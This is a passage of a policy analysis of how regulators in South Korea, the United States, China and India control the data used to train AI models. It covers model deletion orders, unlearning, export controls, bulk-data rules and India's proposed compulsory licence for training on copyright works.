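| Delete the data | Erases the records | None | Inspect the storage, though copies may exist elsewhere |
| Retrain without the data | Starts again with the remaining data | A new model that never learned from the deleted records | Inspect the records of the new training |
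| Unlearning | Adjusts the existing weights | Should behave as if it had not seen the data, but may not | Test whether the data's influence can still be found |
| Destroy the model | Erases the weights and all copies | No model remains | Inspect the servers or trust the company |

Retraining is the cleanest remedy when only part of the data is unlawful. Removing one person's records from Alipay's 16 million would leave the new weights almost identical to the old ones. But without the records of Kakao Pay users, Alipay would probably have had nothing left to train on, so retraining would have had the same effect as destroying the model.

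PIPC's announcement of the order mentions only the model, not what Alipay had to do with the records it had received. If Alipay kept them, it could rebuild a small scoring model quickly and cheaply. An order to destroy a model therefore needs to cover the data too.

Unlearning is attractive for large models, which can cost many millions of dollars to retrain. Developers typically fine-tune the model to perform badly on the material it should forget while keeping its other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, can undo this. Language models treated with methods designed to preserve their general abilities retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83 percent after the researchers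 rounded the weights to four bits. Those methods had changed the weights so little that rounding erased much of the change.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared such treatments with leaving material out from the start. The researchers filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion weights, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such texts, more than ten times as many as treatments applied after training did. This is good evidence that retraining without the data works better than adjusting weights afterwards. But the experiment concerned a broad field of knowledge, and removing one person's details may be easier or harder.

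A regulator that accepted unlearning as a remedy would therefore have to test the model as submitted, after compression, and after further fine-tuning. Unlearning might still be reasonable for someone who wants a chatbot to stop repeating their address, but it would be a poor remedy when a company had no right to use an entire dataset, because the company would keep most of the benefit of training on it.

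### DeepSeek's prompts

PIPC was more lenient three months later with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had become popular in South Korea in January 2025. Investigators found that the app was sending data to servers of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, including users' prompts, which can reveal far more than a wallet balance. DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean app stores in February. In April PIPC told it to stop the unlawful transfers, delete the data it had already sent abroad, publish a privacy policy in Korean, appoint a local representative and accept follow-up checks, according to the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min in IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. DeepSeek also let users opt out of having their prompts used for training.

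None of these measures applied to a model. The difference from the Alipay case is defensible. Alipay had built its model from Kakao Pay's data, whereas a few weeks of Korean prompts would have been a tiny part of DeepSeek's training data, if it used them at all, and the regulator would have struggled to show which model had learned from them. But people therefore had less power over the system that held their most personal data. A company that mixes unlawful data into a very large collection is less likely to lose its model than one that builds a small model from that data alone.

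### American precedents

Before South Korea's order, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had ordered several companies to delete algorithms as well as data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook profiles, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed in 2021 to delete face recognition models it had trained on users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built with data its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

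These orders had a narrower legal basis than PIPC's. The United States has no general data protection law, so the FTC had to show that a company had deceived or unfairly treated consumers, or had broken a specific statute such as the children's privacy law. Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept photos it had promised to delete. PIPC only had to find that Kakao Pay had sent the data abroad without valid consent before it could act against Alipay, which had no direct relationship with most of the people concerned. Lee and Swift (2025), in *South Korea redefines privacy accountability with Alipay as test case*, see the decision as part of a shift in enforcement from mishandled data to the products companies make with it.

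### When destruction is possible

Alipay's model was a favourable case for such an order because one company held it, it had one main purpose, and PIPC could trace the source of its training data. Alipay also depended on Korean business partners, so it had some reason to obey a regulator that could not search its servers. Even so, PIPC would have had to rely largely on Alipay's own evidence that the model was destroyed. Engineers would also still have known which details predict a lack of funds, and could have used that knowledge to design the next model.

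A developer could in principle also erase a large model that it offers only through an app or a paid interface. But it may have used the model to create training data for newer models, or fine-tuned dozens of versions for clients. The regulator would have to decide which of these models the order also covers.

An open-weight model cannot be destroyed once people have downloaded it. A regulator could order the developer to remove the official copy and domestic companies to stop using the model, but it has no practical way to find every copy on private computers or to bind users abroad. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so an order to destroy one would have removed it from DeepSeek's servers but not from the computers of people who had downloaded it. Regulators who want this kind of control over open-weight models therefore have to act before release, for example by requiring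 developers to document their training data. That would seriously burden small developers and delay models that involve no unlawful data.

### Is destruction proportionate?

Min argues for model deletion because it takes away the asset the developer hoped to profit from. A fine of ten cents per user may be less than the model is worth, so a company that expects to keep the model can treat the fine as the price of building it. Deletion also removes the need to estimate the model's value. In the Alipay case, deletion probably did little harm to others, because Apple could charge for each purchase separately, as it presumably could for customers whose payment methods had no score.

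The strongest objection is that destruction cannot be reversed, while the legal question is still open. If the appeal court decides that Kakao Pay lawfully outsourced the work, PIPC will have ordered the destruction of a model whose data was lawful. South Korea's financial regulator has also acknowledged that the line between outsourcing and providing data to a third party is unclear, 박 reports. Banks and payment companies now worry that ordinary contracts for fraud detection or AI services could count as providing data to a third party. A regulator could solve part of this problem by ordering a company to stop using a model immediately but to erase it only after the appeals end.

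Critics also object to the way penalties accumulate. Chae Sang-mi, a business professor at Ewha Womans University, told Kang that the overlapping laws need improvement if they burden companies excessively. This argument is stronger against Kakao Pay's two fines and the police investigation than against the order to Alipay, which was the only sanction PIPC imposed on that company.

The case for destruction weakens as the share of unlawful data falls. Destroying a chatbot used by millions because some of its training posts were obtained unlawfully would punish its users as well as its developer, and retraining might remove the same data with less harm to everyone. A sensible order would consider how much of the model depends on the unlawful data, whether the developer knew, and who else relies on the model. Alipay's model depended heavily on the unlawful data. PIPC also found that Kakao Pay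 had extracted the data in the way Alipay requested, which shows that Alipay helped shape the transfers but not that it knew users had not consented.

The people whose data trained the model had no part in the decision. PIPC opened its investigation after press reports and chose the remedy, and the fines went to the state. None of the 40 million users received compensation from these sanctions, and users who would have preferred a payment to the model's destruction had no way to ask for one. If Kakao Pay later obtained valid consent, Alipay could build much the same model again, and users who refused could keep only their own data out of it.

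## Chinese and American controls on training data

South Korea's regulator acted against Alipay's model because Kakao Pay had sent users' data abroad without valid consent. China and the United States also restrict such transfers, but mainly to protect national security, so a person's consent counts for less. China keeps some data in the country and reviews large exports of the rest. In October 2026 its government proposed banning the export of AI models trained on the most sensitive national data. The US Justice Department prohibits American companies from selling large sets of sensitive personal data to buyers linked to six countries, including China.

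### Storage and export under Chinese law

China passed two data laws in 2021. The Personal Information Protection Law covers information about identifiable people. The Data Security Law covers all data and ranks it by how much its leak or misuse could harm the country. "Important data" is data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public health. "Core data", the highest class, concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy and major public interests. Ministries and local governments identify the important data in their own areas.

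Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and large banks, must store in China the personal and important data they collect there. Other companies must also store personal data in China once they hold data on enough people. Both groups must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before they send the data abroad.

For everyone else, the transfer rule depends on how many people the data covers. Suppose a private hospital group in Shanghai wants to send patient records to its German parent company, which is training a diagnostic model. Health data counts as sensitive, so under rules from March 2024 the CAC must assess the transfer if it covers 10,000 or more patients in a calendar year. Below that number, the group can sign the CAC's standard contract with its parent or get a certificate. For less sensitive data, such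 as shopping histories, the assessment applies above one million people, and a company can send data on fewer than 100,000 people without any of these steps.

The hospital group generally also needs each patient's separate consent to the transfer. A patient can therefore keep her record in China by refusing, but her consent isn't enough to send it to Germany, because the CAC can still block the transfer. Both laws also forbid companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without Chinese approval. A company that is also subject to the American Cloud Act might have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

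These rules have the same gap for models as other transfer rules, because the German parent could train a model on the hospital group's servers in Shanghai and take only the weights out of China.

### Consent and lawful sources

Chinese law does not recognize legitimate interests as a legal basis for using personal data, so Meta could not have used its Cologne argument in China. But a developer may use information that people have published themselves, within a "reasonable" scope, unless they expressly refuse or the use would seriously affect them. A court could well decide that training on old public posts is reasonable. Chinese users would then have roughly what Meta offered Europeans, an opt-out that helps only those who know about it.

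The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply these principles to AI. Developers of services for the Chinese public must take data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal data. They must also take effective steps to make training data more accurate and diverse. An earlier draft would have required them to guarantee the data's accuracy, which developers of large models could not do. The measures do not apply to models that a company uses only internally.

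China's measures require a developer to explain the source, size and type of its training data when regulators ask, but do not require it to inform the people the data describes. Information control was a central aim of China's AI rules, including the draft of these measures, according to research published by the Carnegie Endowment (2023). Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the final measures do little to protect the public and largely signal the state's support for the AI industry.

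Chinese courts have sometimes done more for individuals than this implies. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor after a media company gave her audiobook recordings to a software firm, which used them to make a synthetic voice. The media company owned the copyright in the recordings, but the court held that this did not include the right to let others copy her voice with AI. It awarded her 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. Her case was strong because people could recognise the synthetic voice as hers. Someone whose posts make up a tiny part of a chatbot's training data would find it much harder to prove a claim.

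Chinese financial regulators are drafting guidelines for banks and insurers that would prohibit the use of personal information as training data, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region*. A ban would protect customers who never read privacy notices. It could also stop a bank from training a fraud detector on its own transactions, unless the final text allows anonymised records.

### Checking two million documents

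CoinGeek's *China proposes new regulations for generative AI focusing on data security evaluation* describes an earlier proposal to bar training on data with more than 5 percent "illegal and harmful information", and notes that it was unclear how anyone would measure this. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published a procedure for doing so. Three national standards, on generative AI services, data for pretraining and fine-tuning, and data labelling, took effect in November 2025. The standard on services largely keeps the 2024 procedure. The standards are formally voluntary, but in practice a company has to show that it meets them before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public.

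Imagine a developer in Hangzhou with access to two million documents: 1.2 million news articles, 600,000 forum posts and 200,000 textbook chapters.

1. The developer samples each source before collecting from it. If it checks 1,000 forum posts and finds 62 with illegal or harmful content, the rate is 6.2 percent. This is above the 5 percent limit, so it has to leave out the whole forum. It tests the other sources again after collection.
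2. Reviewers then read at least 4,000 documents drawn at random from the remaining 1.4 million. At least 96 percent have to pass, so the dataset fails if more than 160 documents do.
3. Software, such as keyword filters and classifiers, checks at least 10 percent of the documents, here 140,000. The pass rate has to reach 98 percent, which allows up to 2,800 failures.

The reviewers use a list of 31 risks, which starts with threats to state power and national unity and also covers discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights, including privacy.

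A sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate the overall failure rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, however big the dataset is, but it is much less useful for protecting particular people. If 140 of the 1.4 million documents contain the medical details of one clinic's patients, there is about a two in three chance that the reviewers will see none of those documents. Even if they find one, it counts as only one of the 160 permitted failures. A dataset of this size can pass both tests with about 28,000 unacceptable documents, or 2 percent of the total.

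The test covers a larger share of the data in fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller. With 20,000 recorded sentences in a regional dialect, the reviewers would have to check a fifth of them. Excluding whole sources can remove a community's own speech. A forum where members of a minority argue about politics could easily exceed the 5 percent limit. According to CoinGeek, the proposal also barred material censored on the Chinese internet. Without such sources, the model would learn about that minority mostly from what other people had written.

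The standards also require developers to keep records showing where data came from and to get separate consent for sensitive personal information. Under the 2024 procedure, a chatbot company has to give users a simple way to stop it from training on what they type. Chatbot users therefore have a clearer power to refuse than people whose information developers collect from the web.

### Exporting a model

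On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters, according to the commerce ministry's notice (商务部 2026). The government has revised the list several times since 2001. The July 2025 version added battery technologies. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* interprets this addition as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these technologies.

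The draft would prohibit the export of large models trained on China's core data and then offered as a service, according to *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Models trained on important data would need a licence. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, explains that this would apply to models of any size. A small model fine-tuned on core data could therefore be banned from export, even if its weights revealed none of that data.

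Other entries depend on capability or use. The draft would prohibit exporting AI that writes and alters malicious software, and high-performance agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. It would restrict AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities and some chip designs. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would also restrict voiceprint recognition. Yuyuan Tantian lists numerical criteria that include more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than two trillion parameters and a place among the world's ten most capable models. In January 2025, the Biden administration had used the same 10²⁶ figure in a plan to control exports of closed model weights, but the Trump administration withdrew the plan that May.

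The controls would exempt technology that is already public, through an open release or an academic paper. A new open-source release would still count as an export, but the government would license it automatically and almost at once, according to the Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Chinese developers could therefore keep releasing open-weight models, which developers in many countries use as a base for their own. But they could not lawfully publish new weights trained on core data, because the prohibited category allows no licence.

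Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through a website, an app or a programming interface, which connects their software to the developer's servers. Installing such a model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export. This creates a problem for countries that want to keep their data at home. A foreign hospital using a restricted model through the interface would send patient data to the Chinese provider. Running the model inside the hospital would keep the data there, but the provider would need an export licence. The draft eases this problem by granting automatic licences for deployment on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad and exempting lightweight models that run on the user's device.

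Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including deals already under way. They must report the recipient, destination country, intended use and price. Yuyuan Tantian wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. The account had an interest in reassuring foreign customers, so its report is better evidence of what the government wants to allow than of how it will treat a difficult case. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models.

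Consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not published a final list by early December. Developers may not be able to tell whether their training data includes core or important data, because the authorities do not always publish what belongs in these classes. Under the 2024 transfer rules, companies need not treat data as important for an assessment unless the authorities have notified them or publicly announced that it is. Extending that rule to models would spare developers much guesswork, but it would also allow a model to be exported if officials had been slow to classify its training data.

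### The American rule on bulk data

The US Justice Department's rule took effect on 8 April 2025, under an executive order President Biden signed in 2024. As issued, the rule names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also applies to "covered persons", such as companies at least half owned by owners in these countries, and people who live there or work for their governments. The rule does not require companies to store data in the United States.

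A dataset counts as "bulk" when it exceeds these numbers within twelve months.

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voiceprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
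| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

If a dataset combines several types, the lowest threshold applies to all of it. Certain data about government employees and sensitive government sites has no threshold.

The owner of a fertility app with health records on 12,000 American women may not sell or license them to an AI company in Shenzhen. The owner may sell them to a developer in Paris if the contract forbids resale to a country of concern or a covered person. The owner may hire a Chinese firm to label the records for training only by meeting federal security requirements designed to keep the firm from seeing usable sensitive data. If the app had records on only 9,000 women, this rule would allow the sale to the Shenzhen company, though other privacy laws might prevent it.

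American companies that sell data are therefore the rule's main target. The rule does not cover an American who types her medical history into a Chinese chatbot, because its restriction on data sales applies only to recipients who did not collect the data directly from the person. The Chinese company can thus collect data through its own app that it could not buy from a broker.

### When a model counts as a data sale

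The Justice Department included AI training among the examples it published with the rule. In one, an American company trains a chatbot on bulk sensitive data, and the chatbot can reproduce some of it when users ask. The company sells subscriptions worldwide, including to covered persons. The subscriptions sold to covered persons count as prohibited sales of data, even though the licence covers only the chatbot, because the company knew or should have known that customers could extract the training data.

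In another example, a company scrapes photographs from social media, derives face scans from them and stores the scans in bulk to train face recognition software. It wants to hire a project manager who lives in a country of concern. The photographs were public but the face scans are not, so the company can hire the manager only if it meets the security requirements.

Both examples protect the data. If the company prevented the chatbot from repeating its training data, it could probably license the chatbot to a customer in Beijing, even though the model had learned from millions of Americans' medical records. The American rule resembles the European Data Protection Board's position on anonymous models. China's draft is closer to South Korea's order against Alipay, because the origin of the training data is enough to restrict the model. Unlike the American rule, China's approach covers the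 value a model gains from data. But the Justice Department's test is easier to apply from outside, because investigators can question a chatbot without seeing its training records.

The American rule fits open-weight models less well. It covers sales, licences and "similar commercial transactions", and a free download may be none of these. Publishing the weights of a model that leaks its training data for everyone to download might therefore be legal under the rule, even if selling the model to a Chinese customer would not be.

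### Consent and anonymity

The American ban's thresholds apply even to data that a company has anonymised, pseudonymised or encrypted. The Justice Department also declined to make an exception for people who consent to the sale, so the fertility app could not legally sell the 12,000 women's records to Shenzhen even if all of them agreed.

The department reasonably argues that data can be sensitive even without names. In November 2017 the fitness app Strava published a worldwide map of its users' exercise routes without naming anybody. Two months later, analysts noticed that it showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan where soldiers went running. A foreign intelligence service could also identify people by combining a nameless dataset with stolen records. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background files on about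 21 million people from its personnel agency.

The consent argument is that each sale also affects people who did not agree to it. One woman's genome reveals something about her sister, and one soldier's location reveals where her unit is. The argument is more persuasive for genomes and locations than for most health records. A patient with a rare disease might want a Chinese laboratory to train on her data because no American company is working on a treatment. The rule exempts some clinical research and lets the Justice Department license other transactions, but the patient cannot grant an exception herself.

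Chinese officials make a similar argument about AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry wants to prevent the misuse of systems that could attack critical infrastructure. In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said that other major economies had also imposed export controls and that the government would remove technologies from its export control list as they became outdated. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the updates to the list would stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced technology. That aim is as much economic as security-related, and officials who can restrict a model for either reason have a lot of discretion.

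### Who holds the powers

Both governments have taken over part of the decision that data protection law normally leaves to the individual.

| Power | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| To know | Regulators can ask what a model learned from; people mostly depend on privacy notices | The Justice Department can inspect records of restricted deals; no general federal law informs individuals |
| To refuse | People can withhold consent; the state can also block exports | The Justice Department blocks sales to six countries; refusing training at home depends on state law and company policy |
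| To set conditions | Regulators, through standards and export licences | Federal agencies, through security requirements and licences |
| To withdraw | People can ask for deletion; the effect on a trained model is unclear | The rule gives no such right |
| To share in the gains | By contract or lawsuit | By contract or lawsuit |

China's deletion right could be stronger than it looks. When deletion is technically difficult, the Personal Information Protection Law requires a company to stop all processing except storage and security measures. Read literally, this rule might require a company that cannot remove a person's data from a model to stop running the model. Chinese regulators do not seem to have applied the law this way to a large model, and doing so over a single deletion request would be disproportionate.

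The strongest argument for state control is that individuals cannot see these risks or negotiate over them. Few people who accept a fitness app's terms consider that their data could expose a military base, and data brokers have little reason to warn them.

The Chinese state can refuse on people's behalf, but it can also use their data itself. Public bodies may process personal information without consent when their legal duties require it, and the Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when police or security agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that Chinese police were building a national voice database with help from iFlytek, a speech recognition company, and that the authorities had collected voice samples in Xinjiang, where many Uyghurs live. The export draft would restrict the transfer of voiceprint technology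 to foreigners, but it would not protect Uyghur speakers from how police in China use their voices.

American agencies have a milder version of the same freedom. The rule exempts official government business, and according to a report that the US intelligence community declassified in 2023, its agencies buy commercially available data about people, including Americans. The government can buy location records that a Chinese company is barred from buying. Requiring a warrant would be a stronger safeguard here than any rule on foreign buyers.

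Communities have no formal role in either country's rules. In the 1990s members of the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood to university researchers for a study of diabetes and later found that others had used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. The university settled with them in 2010. The Justice Department's rule would not have prevented this, because everything happened in the United States. The rule also would not cover the sale of 90 members' genomes to a Chinese company, because its threshold is 100 people. In a small tribe, 90 people could be a large share of the members. A tribe of 500 that wanted a Chinese laboratory to train on its members' genomes would need the US government's permission.

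## India's data protection act and proposed training licence

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 normally requires companies to get a person's consent before using their personal data. The exceptions are wide, however, and the consent rules do not take effect until May 2027. In December 2025 a government committee separately proposed a copyright licence under which AI developers would pay for the works they train on and authors could not refuse the use of their work.

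### Consent and its exceptions

Under the act, consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it covers only the data a company needs for its stated purpose. India has no general legal basis like legitimate interests, which Meta relied on in Europe. The act lists certain uses that need no consent, such as medical emergencies, court orders, state benefits and some employment purposes, but commercial AI training is not among them.

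Developers can avoid asking for consent in two situations. The act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else had to publish by law. It also does not apply to processing that is necessary for research, archiving or statistics, as long as nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person and the processing meets standards set out in the 2025 rules. Those standards include keeping the data secure and collecting no more than the research needs. The act does not define research or limit the exemption to universities.

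The government can also exempt any state agency it names, on grounds such as national security and public order. An exempt police force could train a model on its files without anyone's permission.

### A public post and a hospital record

Suppose Meena, a teacher in Pune, writes on a public Instagram account that she has diabetes and that her brother Ravi has had a kidney transplant.

Meena published the fact about herself, so the act does not protect it. A developer can copy the post and train on it without telling her, and she has no right to have it erased. Meta would not need a legal basis to use what Meena wrote about herself, so it would have no legal reason to offer her the opt-out it gave Anna. It is unclear whether the exemption would end if she deleted the post.

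Ravi published nothing, so a developer needs his consent. On paper, he has stronger protection than Karl had in Cologne. But software that collects millions of posts cannot easily tell whose illness a post describes or who first made it public. The new regulator, the Data Protection Board, will have to decide how strictly to apply the consent rule to this kind of collection.

The hospital that treated Ravi holds his scans and blood tests. He agreed to their use for his treatment, but that consent does not cover a company that wants to train a model to predict transplant rejection. The hospital would have to ask him again, unless the training counts as research. The company could argue that it does, because the model would inform decisions about other patients and not about Ravi. A regulator could reply that the research exemption rules out decisions about any individual, and that a diagnostic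 tool is meant to inform such decisions. The regulator's reading is more sensible, because the company's would let it describe almost any medical AI product as research and never ask a patient for consent.

If Ravi consents and later withdraws, the hospital has to stop using his data and erase it, unless another law requires it to keep the record. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so the company could probably keep a model it had already trained. The board will be able to fine companies up to 2.5 billion rupees (under $30 million), with the money going to the state. It will also be able to issue binding directions, which might include an order like South Korea's against Alipay. The board cannot use its main powers before May 2027.

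### When the rules take effect

The government published the rules in November 2025, after a consultation that drew 6,915 comments, according to its Press Information Bureau. The provisions that set up the board took effect at once. Registration opened a year later for consent managers, companies through which people can give, review and withdraw consent for many services in one place. Most of the remaining provisions take effect eighteen months after publication. Taxmann's *India's DPDP Act and Rules 2025* lists the grounds for processing, the duty to give notice and most of the consent provisions among these. The gazette text in DPDP Wiki's *Rule 1. Short title and commencement* gives the same date for the rules on research and transfers.

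Until then, Ravi's record has some protection under rules from 2011, which require companies to get written consent before collecting medical information. Developers have had a year and a half to train under these weaker rules, and the new act does not require them to retrain models they finished before May 2027.

### Transfers and payment data

A 2018 draft of the law would have required companies to keep a copy of almost all personal data in India. The government dropped this requirement after years of objections, many from technology companies. The act as passed allows transfers to any country unless the government names that country as restricted, which is the reverse of the European approach. Ravi's hospital could therefore send his scans to a contractor in most of the world if he had consented to the use.

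The government can still impose stricter requirements under the 2025 rules. On the advice of a committee, it can order large or sensitive data handlers to keep specified data in India. It can also set conditions on giving data to foreign governments. Localisation rules for particular industries remain in force, including one that requires insurers to keep their electronic records in India.

The best-known of these comes from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. Since October 2018, it has required payment companies to store full payment details only in India, with an exception for the foreign part of an international payment. In 2021 it enforced this rule by barring American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new customers in India, in some cases for more than a year.

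Companies may still process an Indian payment abroad, but they must delete the foreign copy within 24 hours or one business day, whichever comes first. A card network could use each day's payment records to update a fraud-detection model in another country before deleting them. The central bank's guidance covers the records but not the model.

### The compulsory licence

The copyright proposal comes from a committee that the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, which oversees the Copyright Office, set up in April 2025. Its working paper, *One Nation One License One Payment*, would give AI developers a compulsory licence to train on every copyright work they have lawfully accessed. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* describes how the money would move. For a novel in Malayalam, it would work like this:

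1. The developer buys the e-book, or finds the novel free online, and trains on it without asking the novelist.
2. Once the developer earns money from the model, it pays a percentage of its global revenue from AI systems trained on copyright works. A committee appointed by the government sets the rate, which the courts can review.
3. A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), collects the payment and divides it among its member organisations, one for each class of works.
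4. The organisation for literary works pays the novelist, who does not have to be a member but does have to register the novel for AI royalties.

The paper does not set a royalty rate. At 1 percent, a developer with $2 billion in global revenue from such systems would pay $20 million a year. Developers would also owe royalties for past training if they still earn money from the resulting models.

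The committee considered letting authors opt out, as they can in the European Union, but rejected the idea. It thought an opt-out would unfairly make creators search for their own work in huge datasets, according to The Star's *Indian AI royalty proposal targets data practices of OpenAI, Google* (2025). It also wanted developers, especially start-ups, to be able to use all lawfully accessible material without negotiating for it, and hoped this would reduce bias and factual errors in models.

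The point about searching datasets is a good reason not to rely on an opt-out alone, but the committee could have combined an opt-out with payment. The point therefore does not explain why authors who can enforce a refusal should lose the right to refuse. The wish to give developers everything better explains the ban.

### Objections from developers and creators

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and most of the committee backed the licence. Nasscom, India's main technology industry association, formally dissented and called the fee a "tax or levy on innovation". Sharma (2025) reports in *Nasscom pushes back against DPIIT plan* that several large technology firms also considered the plan difficult or impossible to carry out. CCIA (2026), an international technology trade association, objected to treating the use of lawfully accessible content as a market failure that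 requires payment.

Nasscom wanted a free exception for training, with a right for authors to reserve their works through machine-readable notices or contract terms. Its plan would have paid creators nothing by default but given them more power to refuse than the committee's proposal did.

Creators' organisations objected mainly to losing that power. The Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, wanted no change to copyright law. Copyright Alliance's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2026), a submission from an American rights holders' group, argues that a compulsory licence treats all works as equally valuable and would destroy a growing market in voluntary deals. The group had counted more than 200 such deals in two years. The submission also argues that the licence breaks the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty that allows exceptions only in special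 cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its author.

The treaty argument is fairly strong, because a licence for all works and all developers is hard to call a special case. The market evidence is less convincing for most creators, because the deals the group names involve large sellers such as Disney, Universal Music and *The New York Times*. Some of the buyers are small, but that doesn't show that small sellers, such as the novelist writing in Malayalam, can get deals.

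The novelist might not gain much from the licence either. Barooah (2026), in *Comments to the DPIIT on their GenAI*, applies a deliberately unrealistic rate of 10 percent to OpenAI's projected annual revenue of $20 billion and divides the result among the billion or more copyright owners that the working paper estimates. Each would get about $2. Only people who registered would share the money, so with ten million registrations each would get $200, or $20 at a more plausible rate of 1 percent. Payments from other developers would add to this, but large publishers would own many of the registered works, and the collecting bodies would have to check who wrote what.

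The licence might also be easy to avoid. India's Copyright Act applies only within India, so a developer that copies the novel onto servers in Singapore and trains there may owe nothing, even if it sells the model in India. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation's *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* predicts that developers would move their training abroad, which would set back India's data sovereignty goals. Parliament could respond by charging developers for selling models in India, wherever they trained them. That charge would be closer to a tax than a licence, and basing it on global revenue would probably provoke a trade dispute.

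The centre, based at a law school near Delhi, also objects that the licence would cover past training, while the requirement of lawful access would apply only to future training. A developer that had trained on pirated books could then pay the royalty and avoid an infringement claim.

### Where the proposal stands

The proposed licence is not law. The government extended the consultation to 6 February 2026. In December 2025, an official said the government expected to amend the Copyright Act within three years, according to LexisNexis' *Copyright Act likely to be amended to address AI issues* (2025). The committee had promised a second paper, on who owns the output of AI systems, for February 2026, but had not prepared it by early October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

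A Delhi High Court ruling has weakened the case for the licence. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused to stop OpenAI from using articles by the Indian news agency ANI. He held provisionally that the training was fair dealing, an exception in the Copyright Act for private or personal use, including research. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that the judge also thought developing a language model would be economically unviable if it required licences from many sources. The committee's single licence was meant to solve this problem, but if training infringes no copyright, developers don't legally need a licence. The ruling is preliminary and limited to ANI's case, so Parliament could still require payment.

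### Authors and the people they describe

Fair dealing is a defence against authors' copyright claims. It does not let a developer use information about Ravi's illness without his consent, and a compulsory copyright licence would not either. Copyright law gives rights to authors, while the data protection act gives rights to the people the data describes.

| Material | Data protection act | Proposed licence |
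|---|---|---|
| Meena's post | Does not cover what she published about herself; a developer needs Ravi's consent for what she wrote about him | Meena could register the text and claim a royalty; Ravi gets nothing |
| Ravi's hospital record | Requires his consent, unless the research exemption applies | Any royalty for the notes and scans would go to whoever owns their copyright, probably the hospital |

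The licence would therefore do nothing for most of the people whose data is in a training set. Even if it worked perfectly, a journalist could earn a royalty for an article about a flood while the families interviewed for it earned nothing.

### Stories without a registered author

Many of India's stories and songs have no known author. Suppose an elder tells a traditional tale in Santali, a language with more than seven million speakers, mostly in eastern India, and a folklorist publishes it in a book. The folklorist can register the book, but the elder cannot register the tale because they did not invent it. The elder may have a performer's right in a sound recording, though it is unclear whether the licence would pay for that. The tale is probably free for anyone to use. So is the Santali language, because copyright does not protect vocabulary or grammar. Indian law gives folklore some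 protection, but Acharya (2026) argues in *Beyond Copyright* that it needs a separate law.

The licence money could be allocated differently. In the 1990s a government research institute in Kerala agreed to give half its income from licensing a herbal medicine to the Kani, an Indigenous people whose members had shown its scientists the plant. Their share went to a trust run for the community. CRCAT could similarly recognise a class of traditional works and pay community bodies. But neighbouring peoples often share the same tales, and somebody would have to decide who represents them. Some communities elsewhere have written their own licences that require developers to share the benefits.

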